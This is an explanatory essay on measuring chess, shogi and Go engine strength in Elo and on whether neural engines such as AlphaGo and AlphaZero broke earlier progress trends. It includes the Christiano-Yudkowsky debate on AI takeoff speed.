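In a large game without a solver, nobody knows how far engines are from perfect play. In the April 2020 Go forum thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, lightvector (Wu, KataGo's author) and moha debated whether such programs could keep improving indefinitely. They measured the remaining room for improvement in classes, where a player one class above another scores 75%, a gap of 191 rating points.

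Moha argued that few classes fit just below perfect play, because Go scores are whole numbers. Suppose White's compensation for moving second is set so that perfect play ends in a draw. A player whose mistakes lose half a point per game on average might lose one point in half the games and nothing in the rest. Against a perfect opponent, this player would lose half the games and draw the others, scoring 25%, which is one class below perfect play. A player who loses only a tenth of a point on average should be much less than one class below.

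Wu replied by imagining four players who lose 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points per game, with little variation from game to game. These points measure how good a position is on a hidden scale, and the value is rounded to a whole result when the game ends. If the starting position is close to the boundary between two results, and the rules exclude draws, each player beats the next weaker one in more than 90% of games. The three gaps then add up to over 1,100 rating points, although the best and worst players differ by only 0.35 points per game.

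This could happen if good players gradually gain control over who gets the last point. Wu compares it to chess, where material does not decide the game under the rules, but a large enough advantage in pieces nearly always leads to checkmate. If a small mistake in Go instead flips the result roughly at random, moha's estimate of one or two classes per point would be about right. Wu did not consider his own model especially likely. Go programs of the time still lost several points per game, so their results could not show which possibility was right.

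One participant, hyperpape, described a long chain of players who all follow the same perfect game, except that each makes one losing move at a different point. A player who errs later beats one who errs earlier, because the earlier mistake takes the game off the shared path before the later one can occur. The rating gaps along the chain add up to tens of thousands of points, though the players would be almost equally strong against anyone else. Another participant, Moha, objected that a rating should reflect results against all kinds of opponents.

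Moha also insisted on including draws, and Wu accepted that they change the answer. With draws, each of his four players would win with White and draw with Black against the next, for a score of about 75%. Three such gaps add up to 573 points. But the best player would score only about 75% against the worst, which implies a gap of 191 points. No set of ratings can fit both results, so either the range is limited or the Elo formula no longer describes the players. Wu concluded that without draws the range has no theoretical limit. Changing White's compensation by half a point would greatly extend the range without making the players any better.

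### When a plateau is evidence about the game

A flat curve is strong evidence of a limit in the game when a solver confirms it, as in Connect Four and on small Hex boards. Othello's solution allows a similar check from the starting position. Researchers can rarely prove that a program plays a larger game perfectly, though they can often easily disprove it.

AlphaZero's shogi rating levelled off below perfect play, as its own losses show. Under perfect play, either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, so there is at least one colour with which a perfect player never loses. AlphaZero lost games with both colours in its 2017 match against Elmo, even with a minute per move. Its training curve came from games at one second per move, when it was weaker still. It also gained from longer thinking time, which a perfect player can't do. MuZero's plateau at about the same rating therefore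 most likely reflects what the two programs have in common.

KataGo shows that progress can continue for years after a training run appears to be finished. Volunteers resumed its training from the end of a run that had stopped in June 2020, and in April 2026 its site still carried an announcement of a new, "very strong" large network. The announcement doesn't include a rating, but it gives no reason to think that Go programs have reached the limit of the game.

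Chess is harder to judge because strong engines draw so many games. A flat rating curve from normal openings mainly shows that the latest versions make few losing mistakes from those openings. To find out whether training has stopped helping, a tester would have to re-rate the same versions from unbalanced openings, against engines that were not used in training.

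## How hardware, thinking time and choice of opponents change a rating gap

The rating gap between two engines depends on their hardware, their thinking time and the other players included in the rating calculation. Changing these can double the gap, eliminate it or reverse it, even when both programs stay the same.

### Equal time, equal positions and equal hardware

Even on the same processor, the rating gap can depend on whether the engines get equal time or examine equal numbers of positions per move. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compares Stockfish 13 using its NNUE network with the same program using the old handcrafted evaluation. In that test, the network version led by about 100 rating points when each version examined 64 million positions per move. But the handcrafted version is about twice as fast, which cuts the lead to an estimated 50 or 60 points at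 equal time. With fewer than 700 to 800 positions per move, the handcrafted version was level or slightly ahead.

Letting both engines search the same number of positions isolates the quality of the evaluation but doesn't penalize a slow evaluation for its extra computation. Giving them equal time accounts for speed as well, so it is the better rule for deciding which version to use.

Equal thinking time does less to make a match fair when one engine runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU, because the comparison also depends on which two chips are chosen. Chess testers often describe the balance between the chips with the "Leela ratio". The forum thread *How do you know if your cpu is equal to your gpu?* traces this ratio to AlphaZero's 2017 match with Stockfish, in which Stockfish examined 875 positions for each one that AlphaZero examined. Testers call that balance a Leela ratio of 1.0.

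In the same thread, jp (2020) calculated how many positions Stockfish would examine for each Leela position if both engines used equal power. Leela examined 50,456 positions a second on a 280-watt graphics card, or 180 per watt. Stockfish examined 27.3 million a second on a 91-watt processor, or 300,000 per watt. The ratio is therefore about 1,660 to 1. Adding 65 watts for the processor needed to run the graphics card raises it to 2,050 to 1.

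The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how far each rule moves the rating gap in Stockfish's favour. It assumes that Leela loses 50 points with each halving of its speed, about what Stockfish 9 gained in slow games from a doubling.

| Rule | Stockfish positions per Leela position | Halvings of Leela's speed | Shift towards Stockfish in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of the 2017 AlphaZero match | 875 | 0 | 0 |
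| Equal power, counting the card alone | 1,660 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Equal power, counting the card and its processor | 2,050 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Ordinary desktop with a cheap graphics card | 3,400 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Budget desktop without a separate card | 8,400 | 3.3 | 165 |
| Both engines on the same processor | 450,000 | 9.0 | 450 or more |

Equal power or an ordinary desktop would therefore move the gap by at least about as much as Stockfish's typical winning margin over Leela in championships. An equal number of positions would instead favor Leela. At 100 positions per move, Leela reached about 3000 on the scale used in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, strong enough to beat any human. Stockfish needed several hundred positions just to beat a good club player. Either engine can thus win by a wide margin, depending on the rule used to match them.

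Comparing engines on hardware of equal price seems more practical, though the result depends on the budget and on what the buyer already owns. Blass (2018), in *For a chess engine, which gives more Elo per dollar?*, notes that Stockfish on the slowest processor is weaker than Leela on the fastest graphics card. jp would count only the extra cost for someone who already has a computer, which favours Stockfish unless that computer has a good graphics card.

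The age of the chips matters too. In *Leela has no chance on anything below RTX cards series*, Ivec (2019) put a fairly new graphics card into a computer with a processor from 2008. A close relative of Stockfish running on the old processor still beat Leela by 80 to 100 points. Comparing engines at equal electrical power has a similar weakness. In *Leela Chess Zero Makes Mind-Blowing Piece Sacrifice!*, Milos (2020) objected that a chip made with a newer manufacturing process does more work per watt, so the result partly reflects differences in chip manufacturing.

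Even the Leela ratio can change on the same hardware, because Leela examines more positions with a smaller network. jp preferred a proposal from Leela's forum to find the point where each engine stops gaining much from more search and compare the engines there. This makes the comparison independent of the choice of hardware, but it only shows how the engines perform when they have ample hardware.

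Testers can also correct for hardware differences by adjusting thinking time. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess halved Stockfish's time against Leela, which probably changed the rating gap by more than the 14 points that separated the best Leela versions from Stockfish.

### Elo points per doubling of speed

Doubling an engine's speed has the same effect as doubling its thinking time, so testers can measure the gain by having a program play a copy of itself that gets twice as much time. *Experiments* reports such matches for Stockfish 9.

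| Time of the slower copy for 40 moves | Games | Draws | Gain from doubling in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 55% | 109 |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 59% | 94 |
| 1 minute | 500 | 61% | 83 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 63% | 66 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 65% | 46 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 61% | 52 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 67% | 45 |

The gain clearly falls as games get longer, but the last two figures each have a margin of error of about 40 points, so it is unclear whether the gain keeps falling after five minutes.

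*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* covers a wider range by starting Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move and halving that number 12 times. The first four halvings lowered its rating by 97 points in total, the next four by 403 and the last four by 899. The losses from individual halvings vary irregularly, partly because the matches with the most positions per move had only 100 games, but luck cannot explain the ninefold difference between the first four halvings and the last four.

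The rating gain from doubling the number of positions searched per move varies between engines. Houdini 3, a chess engine from 2013, gained more than 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8's gain dropped below 70 points at around 1 million.

All these figures come from programs playing against themselves, so they are probably too high for games against other opponents. In 2003, chess programmers commonly assumed a gain of 50 to 80 Elo points per doubling of speed, while the Swedish rating list suggested 35. Nerici (2003) thought self-play might explain part of the difference, in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*.

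By March 2026, Blass (2026) put the gain for top chess engines from more thinking time at almost zero in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*. One reply pointed out that if this held at every speed, an engine could keep halving its time without getting weaker. H. G. Muller noted that in any game, extra time must stop helping once an engine has enough to solve the game. The near-zero gain may also mostly reflect draws, since doubling Stockfish's search still added 105 points in the test from lopsided openings.

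Multiplying the number of processor threads raises an engine's rating less than multiplying its thinking time by the same factor. In *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a copy of data from the Stockfish project, Stockfish gained 179 points from using eight threads instead of one and 218 points from eight times as much thinking time. Threads duplicate some of one another's work, so a report that gives only the number of cores overstates the difference in search.

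*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* measures how much of the rating gap between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021, faster hardware can close. Good home processors became about eight times faster over those years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation closed 189 points of the gap, or 63 points per doubling. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the factor could be different in slower games.

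### When fast and slow games disagree

More thinking time often narrows a rating gap. Running on eight threads gained Stockfish 327 points when each player had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, but 179 points with six times as long. Given more time, the copy with fewer threads can find more of the good moves, and more games end in draws.

However, gaps between different programs do not always narrow. The Stockfish project played 40,000 games between each pair of successive versions at each of these time limits.

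| Versions | Gap in fast games | Gap with six times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 7 and 8 | 96 | 100 |
| Stockfish 8 and 9 | 58 | 69 |
| Stockfish 9 and 10 | 71 | 66 |

The error margins are only about two points, so luck is unlikely to explain the ten-point increase between versions 8 and 9. An improvement that helps mainly in deeper searches will matter more in slow games.

Rankings can reverse as well. On one rating list in April 2018, Vajolet2 led Alfil by 56 points at 4 minutes for 40 moves and trailed it by 9 at 20 minutes. This is weak evidence of a real reversal. Each rating may rest on as few as 300 games, and *Experiments* chose these two engines because their ratings had risen so much. The top five engines were in the same order on all five lists that *Experiments* compared.

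A far larger reversal appears when testers limit search depth instead of time. In games between the older engine ProDeo and Stockfish 8, ProDeo scored 92%, a lead of 429 rating points, when both searched four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. When both searched 12 moves ahead, ProDeo scored 30% and trailed by 147 points.

Engines searching to the same depth can do very different amounts of work. Stockfish skips or shortens so many branches that a shallow search misses a great deal, but it reaches a given depth much sooner than ProDeo and would search deeper in a timed game. Depth isn't comparable even between versions of the same engine. Stockfish 10 has to search about 143 times as many positions as Stockfish 15.1 to reach depth 49. A rating gap measured at equal depth is therefore a poor guide to which engine would win a timed game.

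### Why rating gaps do not always add up

The Elo formula assumes that if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200. This can fail when players beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. A 75% score corresponds to a gap of 191 points. Adding the gaps from A to B and from B to C puts A 382 points ahead of C, which predicts a score of 90%, but A scores only 25%.

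If every pair plays equally often, each engine scores 50% overall. A rating program gives all three the same rating and predicts an even result in every match. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the general condition. For every three players,

gap(A, B) + gap(B, C) + gap(C, A) = 0

Here the sum is 573 points, so no set of Elo ratings can predict all three results.

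Adding copies of one engine distorts the ratings further. With ten copies of B instead of one, A gets ten easy opponents and C gets ten hard ones. If every pair still plays equally often, A is rated about 140 points above B and C about 140 below it. A then leads C by about 280 points, although C still beats A in three games out of four. Including many close relatives of one engine can distort a rating list in the same way.

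Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs in published results. A version of AlphaGo with the value network beat one with the policy network 70% of the time. The policy version won all its games against Zen, an older program, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to these three and five other programs picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When the researchers gave each program two extra numbers to describe its style, the new predictions had the right favourite in all three. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because a formula with three times as many adjustable numbers will fit the same results better.

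*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that such cycles are most common among players of medium strength and rare near the top and bottom. If so, rating gaps between the strongest engines should be closer to additive.

In their proof for Go, each player places stones on its half of the board in an order that encodes its identity, about 1,000 bits of information. Both players then look up who should win in an agreed table, and the loser resigns. The table can specify any pattern of results, including a cycle of 2^1000 players. Nobody would seriously play like this, so the proof shows only that the rules of Go allow huge cycles.

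The evidence about strong players comes from experiments in which Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 programs per game by varying the search depth and random choices of alpha-beta and Monte Carlo tree search. They found the expected shape, widest in the middle, in small games such as Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. But their sample was unlikely to include a program trained to exploit one opponent, like those that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs, so cycles near the top may be easier to find by searching for them deliberately.

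Gaps can fail to add up even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give each player a strength u and a consistency v, and write the gap between players i and j as

gap = vᵢ · vⱼ · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 200, 100 and 0, and consistencies of 1, 2 and 1. A then leads B by 1 · 2 · 100 = 200 points, and B leads C by 2 · 1 · 100 = 200. A also leads C by 1 · 1 · 200 = 200. The order is clear, but adding the first two gaps would put A 400 points ahead of C, twice its true lead.

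Elo can even rank players in the wrong order. In an example like those Bertrand and colleagues describe, player 1 scores 55% against each of players 2 and 3, while player 2 scores 95% against player 3. If each pair plays the same number of games, player 2 has the highest total score because of its wins over player 3. Elo then rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1, even though player 1 outscores both opponents in their direct games.

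Bertrand and colleagues also tested their method on 4.7 million online chess games between strong human players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model had no cycles. In the video game StarCraft II, the ordering was less clear even with more than 200 meetings per pair. The chess result supports using ratings to rank chess players, but it doesn't show that rating gaps add up between engines as different as Stockfish and Leela.

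### Errors in chained comparisons

If A leads B by 400 ± 100 points and B leads C by 300 ± 50, the estimated gap between A and C is 700 points. When the two measurements are independent, the errors combine as

√(100² + 50²) ≈ 112

The result is 700 ± 112 points, or between 588 and 812. At a gap of 700 points, C should score about one point in 57 games, with a range of one in 30 to one in 108. Most of the error comes from the less precise measurement, so playing more games between B and C would barely reduce it.

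If both gaps come from the same rating list, an error in B's rating raises one gap and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the sum.

The margin of 112 covers only luck, not errors that push in one direction, which do not shrink with more games. For example, the Stockfish team's tests of new versions against old ones add up to a 631-point gap between versions 3 and 13, but the gap is 379 points on CCRL's list, which includes many other engines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes the difference to self-testing.

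The experiment with extra computation provides a rough check on the two figures. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation, or five doublings. At 63 points per doubling, that comes to 315 points, much closer to CCRL's figure than to the team's.

Suppose the 400-point gap between A and B came from tests among versions of one engine, and the same inflation applied. The gap against other opponents would be only 240 points, so A's lead over C would be 540. That is below the calculated range of 588 to 812, even though the arithmetic was correct.

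Linking two lists through a shared engine adds another bias, because that engine may have different hardware, time limits and opponents on each. In July 2018, Stockfish 9 led Shredder 13 by 220 points on CCRL's fast list and by 180 on its slow one. On another group's lists, the lead was between 225 and 236. Most of these ratings came from thousands of games, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole spread. The estimate that linked AlphaZero to later shogi engines through Elmo has the same weakness.

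Long chains of engines can also make a rating gap too small. One rating list placed Rebel 6, a 1990s chess engine running on a computer of that period, 1,129 points behind Stockfish 13. At that gap, Rebel would be expected to draw about three games in 1,000. It should have done better on a modern computer, but it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish 14. The chain linking the two engines may have understated the gap. Rebel also ran through an adapter and faced a newer Stockfish than the one on the list, which could also explain the result.

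Results against common opponents can help to check an indirect rating gap. On the shogi server Floodgate, the 16-thread entry in *Suisho11beta v922dev pet1204 16T+5a51531* was rated 428 points above the four-core entry in *62KIN Suisho11 4c+5aa622c*. Against the four opponents that appear in both records, the 16-thread entry won 24 of 26 games and the four-core entry won 11 of 27, which converts to a gap of almost 500 points. The exact figure is unreliable with so few games, but differences in opponent strength evidently do not explain the large gap.

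### What a report of a rating gap must state

A reader can interpret a gap, or repeat the test, only if the report includes:

- The numbers of wins, draws and losses, separately for each side of the board, because moving first can be a large advantage.
- The exact versions, networks and settings. Asking Stockfish to display its two best lines instead of one costs it 97 points, because it has to search both properly.
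- The processor, graphics card and memory, with each engine's measured speed in positions per second.
- The time limit, and whether the engines could think during the opponent's turn.
- The openings, and whether each engine played both sides of them.
- For an indirect gap, all the players in the calculation, the rating program, and the anchor.

In a match between two copies of Stockfish, the copy with eight threads won 476 games, drew 521 and lost 3. The games were played at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, from a named set of openings. Anyone can recalculate the lead of 179 ± 14 rating points from those counts, but nobody could repeat the match exactly because the entry doesn't give the processor or the Stockfish version.

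Another useful measure is the speed factor, or how much faster one engine reaches the same quality of play as another. The Stockfish team, for example, estimates that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. When most games are drawn, a speed factor is easier to interpret than a rating gap, but it also depends on the hardware and the time limit.

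## Whether neural engines broke the trend

Game engines improve every year, so a rating gap alone does not show whether a new engine was ahead of the trend. A lead of 200 points might equal one year of ordinary progress in Go but four in chess, so forecasters convert gaps into years. Board games have some of the longest records of AI performance, and people who expect gradual AI progress and people who expect sudden jumps have both cited them as evidence.

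### Converting points into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written by a group that studies how AI may develop, measures a jump like this:

discontinuity = (new level − old level) / earlier yearly gain − years since the old level

In an example from AI Impacts, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of at least ten years substantial and those of at least 100 years large.

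Estimating the earlier yearly gain takes the most judgement. A researcher picks a stretch of the record that looks like a single trend and calculates the average yearly gain from its first and last points, without fitting a line to the points in between. Faster progress counts as a new trend only after two jumps in a row. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, a field that stagnates for a long time and then returns to its earlier trend in one step has no discontinuity.

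AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for technologies whose progress seemed likely to have jumped, so it offers its results only as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are.

Elo ratings suit the method because they have tended to rise in a straight line. A steady gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) points out that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the underlying scores. A jump measured in years is the same size on either scale if the forecaster extends the rating as a straight line and the odds as an exponential curve.

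### Chess before neural engines

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with hardware accounting for very roughly half of the gain. The best single source of data was the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard machines. Its top year-end rating rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007.

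A later study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, assumed a straight-line trend in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress. The only notable jump, in 2008, put ratings four years ahead of the trend, which at 50 points a year means a rise of about 250 points in a single year.

Much of that jump came from new computers. In 2008 the Swedish testers doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit system, and the average program gained 120 points. Deep Rybka 3 took the lead on the list at the same time. Other lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, so Grace concluded that both the engine and the machines had contributed. If hardware supplied 120 of the 250 points, the other 130 put the engine only about a year and a half ahead of the trend. The leader's rating then hardly moved for several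 years, which brought it back towards the trend.

The Swedish study has little bearing on neural engines, because the list never included AlphaZero and the data end two years before Stockfish adopted NNUE.

### Chess after AlphaZero

*ELO progression measured by year* uses CCRL's ratings of the best engine on a single processor for the later period. The top rating rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3352 in 2017 and 3506 in 2021, an average gain of about 39 points a year in both periods. The best engine gained 38 points in 2020, when Stockfish replaced its handcrafted evaluation with a neural network, so the change did not visibly alter the trend on this list.

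In the Stockfish team's own tests, however, version 12, the first with NNUE, was about 130 rating points stronger than version 11. The 150-point gain from version 8 to version 11 had taken three years.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Earlier gain per year | Years passed | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, 2017 | 100 | 39 | 1 | 1.6 |
| AlphaZero and the Stockfish of January 2018 | About 52 | 39 | 0 | 1.3 |
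| Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 11, team's tests | 130 | About 50 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Best engine on CCRL, 2019 to 2020 | 38 | 39 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows describe nearly the same event. The team's figure is larger partly because it comes from self-testing in short games. By either figure, the jump equals far less than ten years of progress.

The figures for AlphaZero are less reliable because the gap and the yearly gain were measured under different conditions. CCRL's leader in late 2017 was a close relative of Stockfish, rated 51 points above Stockfish 8. Yet in DeepMind's long games, the newest Stockfish did almost exactly as well against AlphaZero as Stockfish 8 had. If a year of progress on CCRL added almost nothing under DeepMind's conditions, AlphaZero's 52-point lead in those games may have represented more than 1.3 years of progress. Results against Leela suggest that Stockfish took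 roughly two years to catch up, so the 1.3-year estimate was probably not far off.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Grace reads AlphaZero's 2017 rating as just below 3500 from a small figure in DeepMind's paper. The top engine on the Swedish list was rated 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020. The two scales have different anchors, so although these numbers also suggest a lead of about two years, they add little support for that estimate.

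### Shogi

AlphaZero's 400-point lead over Elmo equals four years of progress at 100 points a year, or two years at 200. Shogi has no record as long and controlled as the Swedish chess list, so any estimate of the earlier yearly gain relies on rougher evidence.

One estimate uses the best human players as a common reference. On the online server Shogi Club 24, the engine Ponanza reached a rating of 3453 in 2013, which was 141 points above the highest human rating of the year before. Larry Kaufman put the engine Dolphin about 1,000 points above the best human in early 2020, and about 400 above the Elmo of 2017. Elmo was therefore about 600 points above the best human, and the yearly gain between 2013 and 2017 was

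(600 − 141) / 4 ≈ 115 points

The 2017 comparison in *Truth From Zero?* implies faster progress. It put the best shogi program more than 1,500 points above the best human. If that program was AlphaZero, Elmo was about 1,100 points above the best human, and engines had gained about 240 points a year since 2013.

Isozaki's December 2017 forecast of making up 100 to 200 points in one or two years implies a gain of roughly 100 points a year, which is near the lower figure.

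| Earlier gain per year | 400 points in years | After subtracting the 7 months since Elmo's title |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 115 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 240 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

AlphaZero was therefore 1 to 3.5 years ahead of the trend in shogi. The figure may be lower, because several engines had probably passed Elmo by December 2017. In one-second games, where AlphaZero led by at most 200 points, it was 0 to 1.5 years ahead.

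The best free engines seem to have caught up in a little over two years. This fits the conversion, but it does not show that handcrafted engines would have caught up without neural networks. The gain of about 150 points a year from Elmo to Dolphin included the switch to NNUE, so the older engines closed the gap partly by adopting neural evaluation.

### Christiano's calculation for Go

Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had improved by about one stone (one step of handicap) a year for three decades. They improved unevenly. In the Ing Challenge, a series of handicap games against strong young players, the record once went from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another point it didn't change for three years. Four stones in one year is about three years more progress than the average rate would give, so jumps of that size had happened long before AlphaGo.

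In September 2021, Paul Christiano used this record in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both had long written about the dangers of advanced AI, Christiano at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center, and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had published Grace's study. Christiano expected AI to have large economic effects for years before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought the most important changes could come with little warning, and considered AlphaGo an example of how abruptly AI can improve. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of that jump.

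Christiano first counted in stones and got a lead of about six years over the trend. He then repeated the calculation in Elo. DeepMind equates one stone with 230 points, and Christiano took the earlier rate of progress to be closer to 200 points a year. He put DeepMind's best program about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

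Christiano called the program AlphaZero, but the rating comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper. He subtracted at least two years because AlphaGo Zero played on faster hardware, and an additional amount because self-play ratings exaggerate large gaps, which left seven to nine years. He later raised his best guess to about 10 years without a further calculation, and agreed that this was much more than his original five.

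The result depends heavily on the earlier rate. At 230 points a year, the unadjusted figure is nine years instead of 11. If progress had slowed to 100 points a year before AlphaGo, the same gap would be 27 years ahead of the trend. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 account of the debate, quotes a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen arguing that progress with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search had stalled. The gap is also uncertain, and every 200 points of error in AlphaGo Zero's rating changes the result by a year.

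Splitting the 11 years by program shows that they came in stages. The table starts from Crazy Stone's rating of about 1,900 and, like Christiano's calculation, treats it as the 2012 level.

| Program | Date | Gain in points | Gain in years at 200 a year | Years passed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 1,240 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 595 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
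| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 327 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 3,281 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 11.4 |

No single step equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so none would count as a substantial discontinuity under AI Impacts' rule. If DeepMind had published only the final program, the same progress would have counted as one. When a laboratory improves a program several times in two years, the size of the largest recorded jump depends on how often it publishes results.

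The first AlphaGo was about three years ahead of this trend, less than many people thought at the time. After it beat Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote in January 2016 that it had broken the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. His estimate matched what some experts had expected. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom estimated that programs improving by one amateur rank a year might beat the world champion in about ten years.

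Other forecasts came much closer. According to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only one year too early. Brundage adds that the trend slowed after that forecast, so the same calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano had chosen a metric that made the past look predictable. He asked what the graph would look like if someone measured chess engines in pawn handicaps, and thought Elo was the obvious scale. He also doubted that Go programs had really reached the fifth amateur rank by 2012, and thought that going from there to the level of the top professionals was an enormous leap for four years.

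Christiano replied that he used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of past progress predated AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the first point. The Elo calculation uses the scale Yudkowsky preferred and a yearly gain that Grace published in 2013, so the objection does not weaken it.

His wider complaint is harder to answer. He said people who like smooth graphs can always find industries and measures that have them. AI Impacts did the opposite and looked for jumps. But it also left out measures that nobody cared about, which required someone to judge which measures those were.

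Yudkowsky's other reply was that a small addition to familiar technology can produce a large change in performance, as it had with AlphaGo. AlphaGo was built almost entirely from existing parts, including neural networks, tree search and specialised chips. Those forerunners are easy to find in hindsight, but they did not appear as intermediate points on a graph of Go strength.

This argument is a little weaker because two small teams were already adding neural networks to Go programs in 2015. Facebook's program gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months, Brundage reports, and a test version of Zen briefly reached the seventh rank on a public server. Both programs were between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo in strength, but they came only months before AlphaGo.

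Christiano's main answer was that very little effort had gone into Go. When few people work in a field and it has little money, many improvements remain unmade, so a well-funded newcomer can make several at once and produce a sudden jump in performance. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology attracts investment, and expected companies to invest enormous sums in AI before it could transform the world.

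### Does investment explain the jump?

The three games fit Christiano's explanation. Chess had the longest history of professional development, and neural engines were at most about two years ahead of its trend. Shogi had an annual championship with dozens of teams that shared code, and the jump was one to three and a half years. Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs; the jump in Go was about ten years.

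DeepMind spent far more on Go than anyone before it. Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, and its largest version ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs. He read DeepMind's charts as showing that AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. He argued that forecasters should correct for hardware, training data and team size before saying AlphaGo broke the trend, and that it wasn't obvious whether it would still break the trend after those corrections.

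Some of these corrections don't apply to later programs. Brundage had written that learning without human games would be more impressive, and AlphaGo Zero learned that way the following year. It also played on only four TPUs, so faster hardware during play explains less of the final 3,200 points than of the first AlphaGo's lead. The corrections for team size and training cost still apply.

*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists sponsorship by large corporations, neural networks and cheap parallel computing among the causes of progress from early 2016. These all arrived within about two years, so the record cannot show how much money alone would have achieved. Spending more on the older methods might have achieved little. Go programs also lacked a good evaluation function until neural networks supplied one, which could explain the large jump in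 strength even if earlier teams had been well funded.

Christiano suggested a more direct test, which is to plot Go strength against total research spending instead of time. He guessed that this graph would be much smoother. Drawing it would require figures for DeepMind's spending on each version of AlphaGo.

Yudkowsky would not find even a smooth graph reassuring. He thinks investors may wait for an exciting result before funding a large project, and that earlier results may not be exciting enough. In that case the money would arrive late and suddenly, as it did in Go. Christiano's forecast assumes investors will recognise the value of weaker systems early. The three games show how a field's history may affect the size of a jump, but they don't show how investors will behave.

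### How general the evidence is

An Elo rating measures strength at one game, so AlphaZero's chess rating does not reflect its ability to learn three games with one method. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021, saying that DeepMind's work on chess had aimed more at generality than at raw strength. A lead of one or two years on a chess rating list can therefore understate how unusual the program was. A measure such as the expert time needed to build a champion engine for a new game might have shown a much larger jump, but nobody kept such a record.

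Generality was central to an earlier argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to advance slowly as many companies accumulated specialised knowledge and components. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero looked like evidence against this, because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger, and because a single laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else. In about two years, programs had gone from never seriously threatening professionals to far surpassing them.

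Go is an unusually favourable case for such a program. The rules are complete, nothing on the board is hidden, and a computer can play millions of games against itself and determine who won each one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go was a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but replied that people had needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He thought Hanson's position could still hold if real-world knowledge were much harder to acquire quickly than knowledge of Go.

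DeepMind's lead was also short. In 2019, KataGo surpassed the published open programs with a small fraction of their computation. Its developer could draw on DeepMind's papers, so this is evidence that methods spread quickly once published. A laboratory that kept its method secret might have stayed ahead longer.

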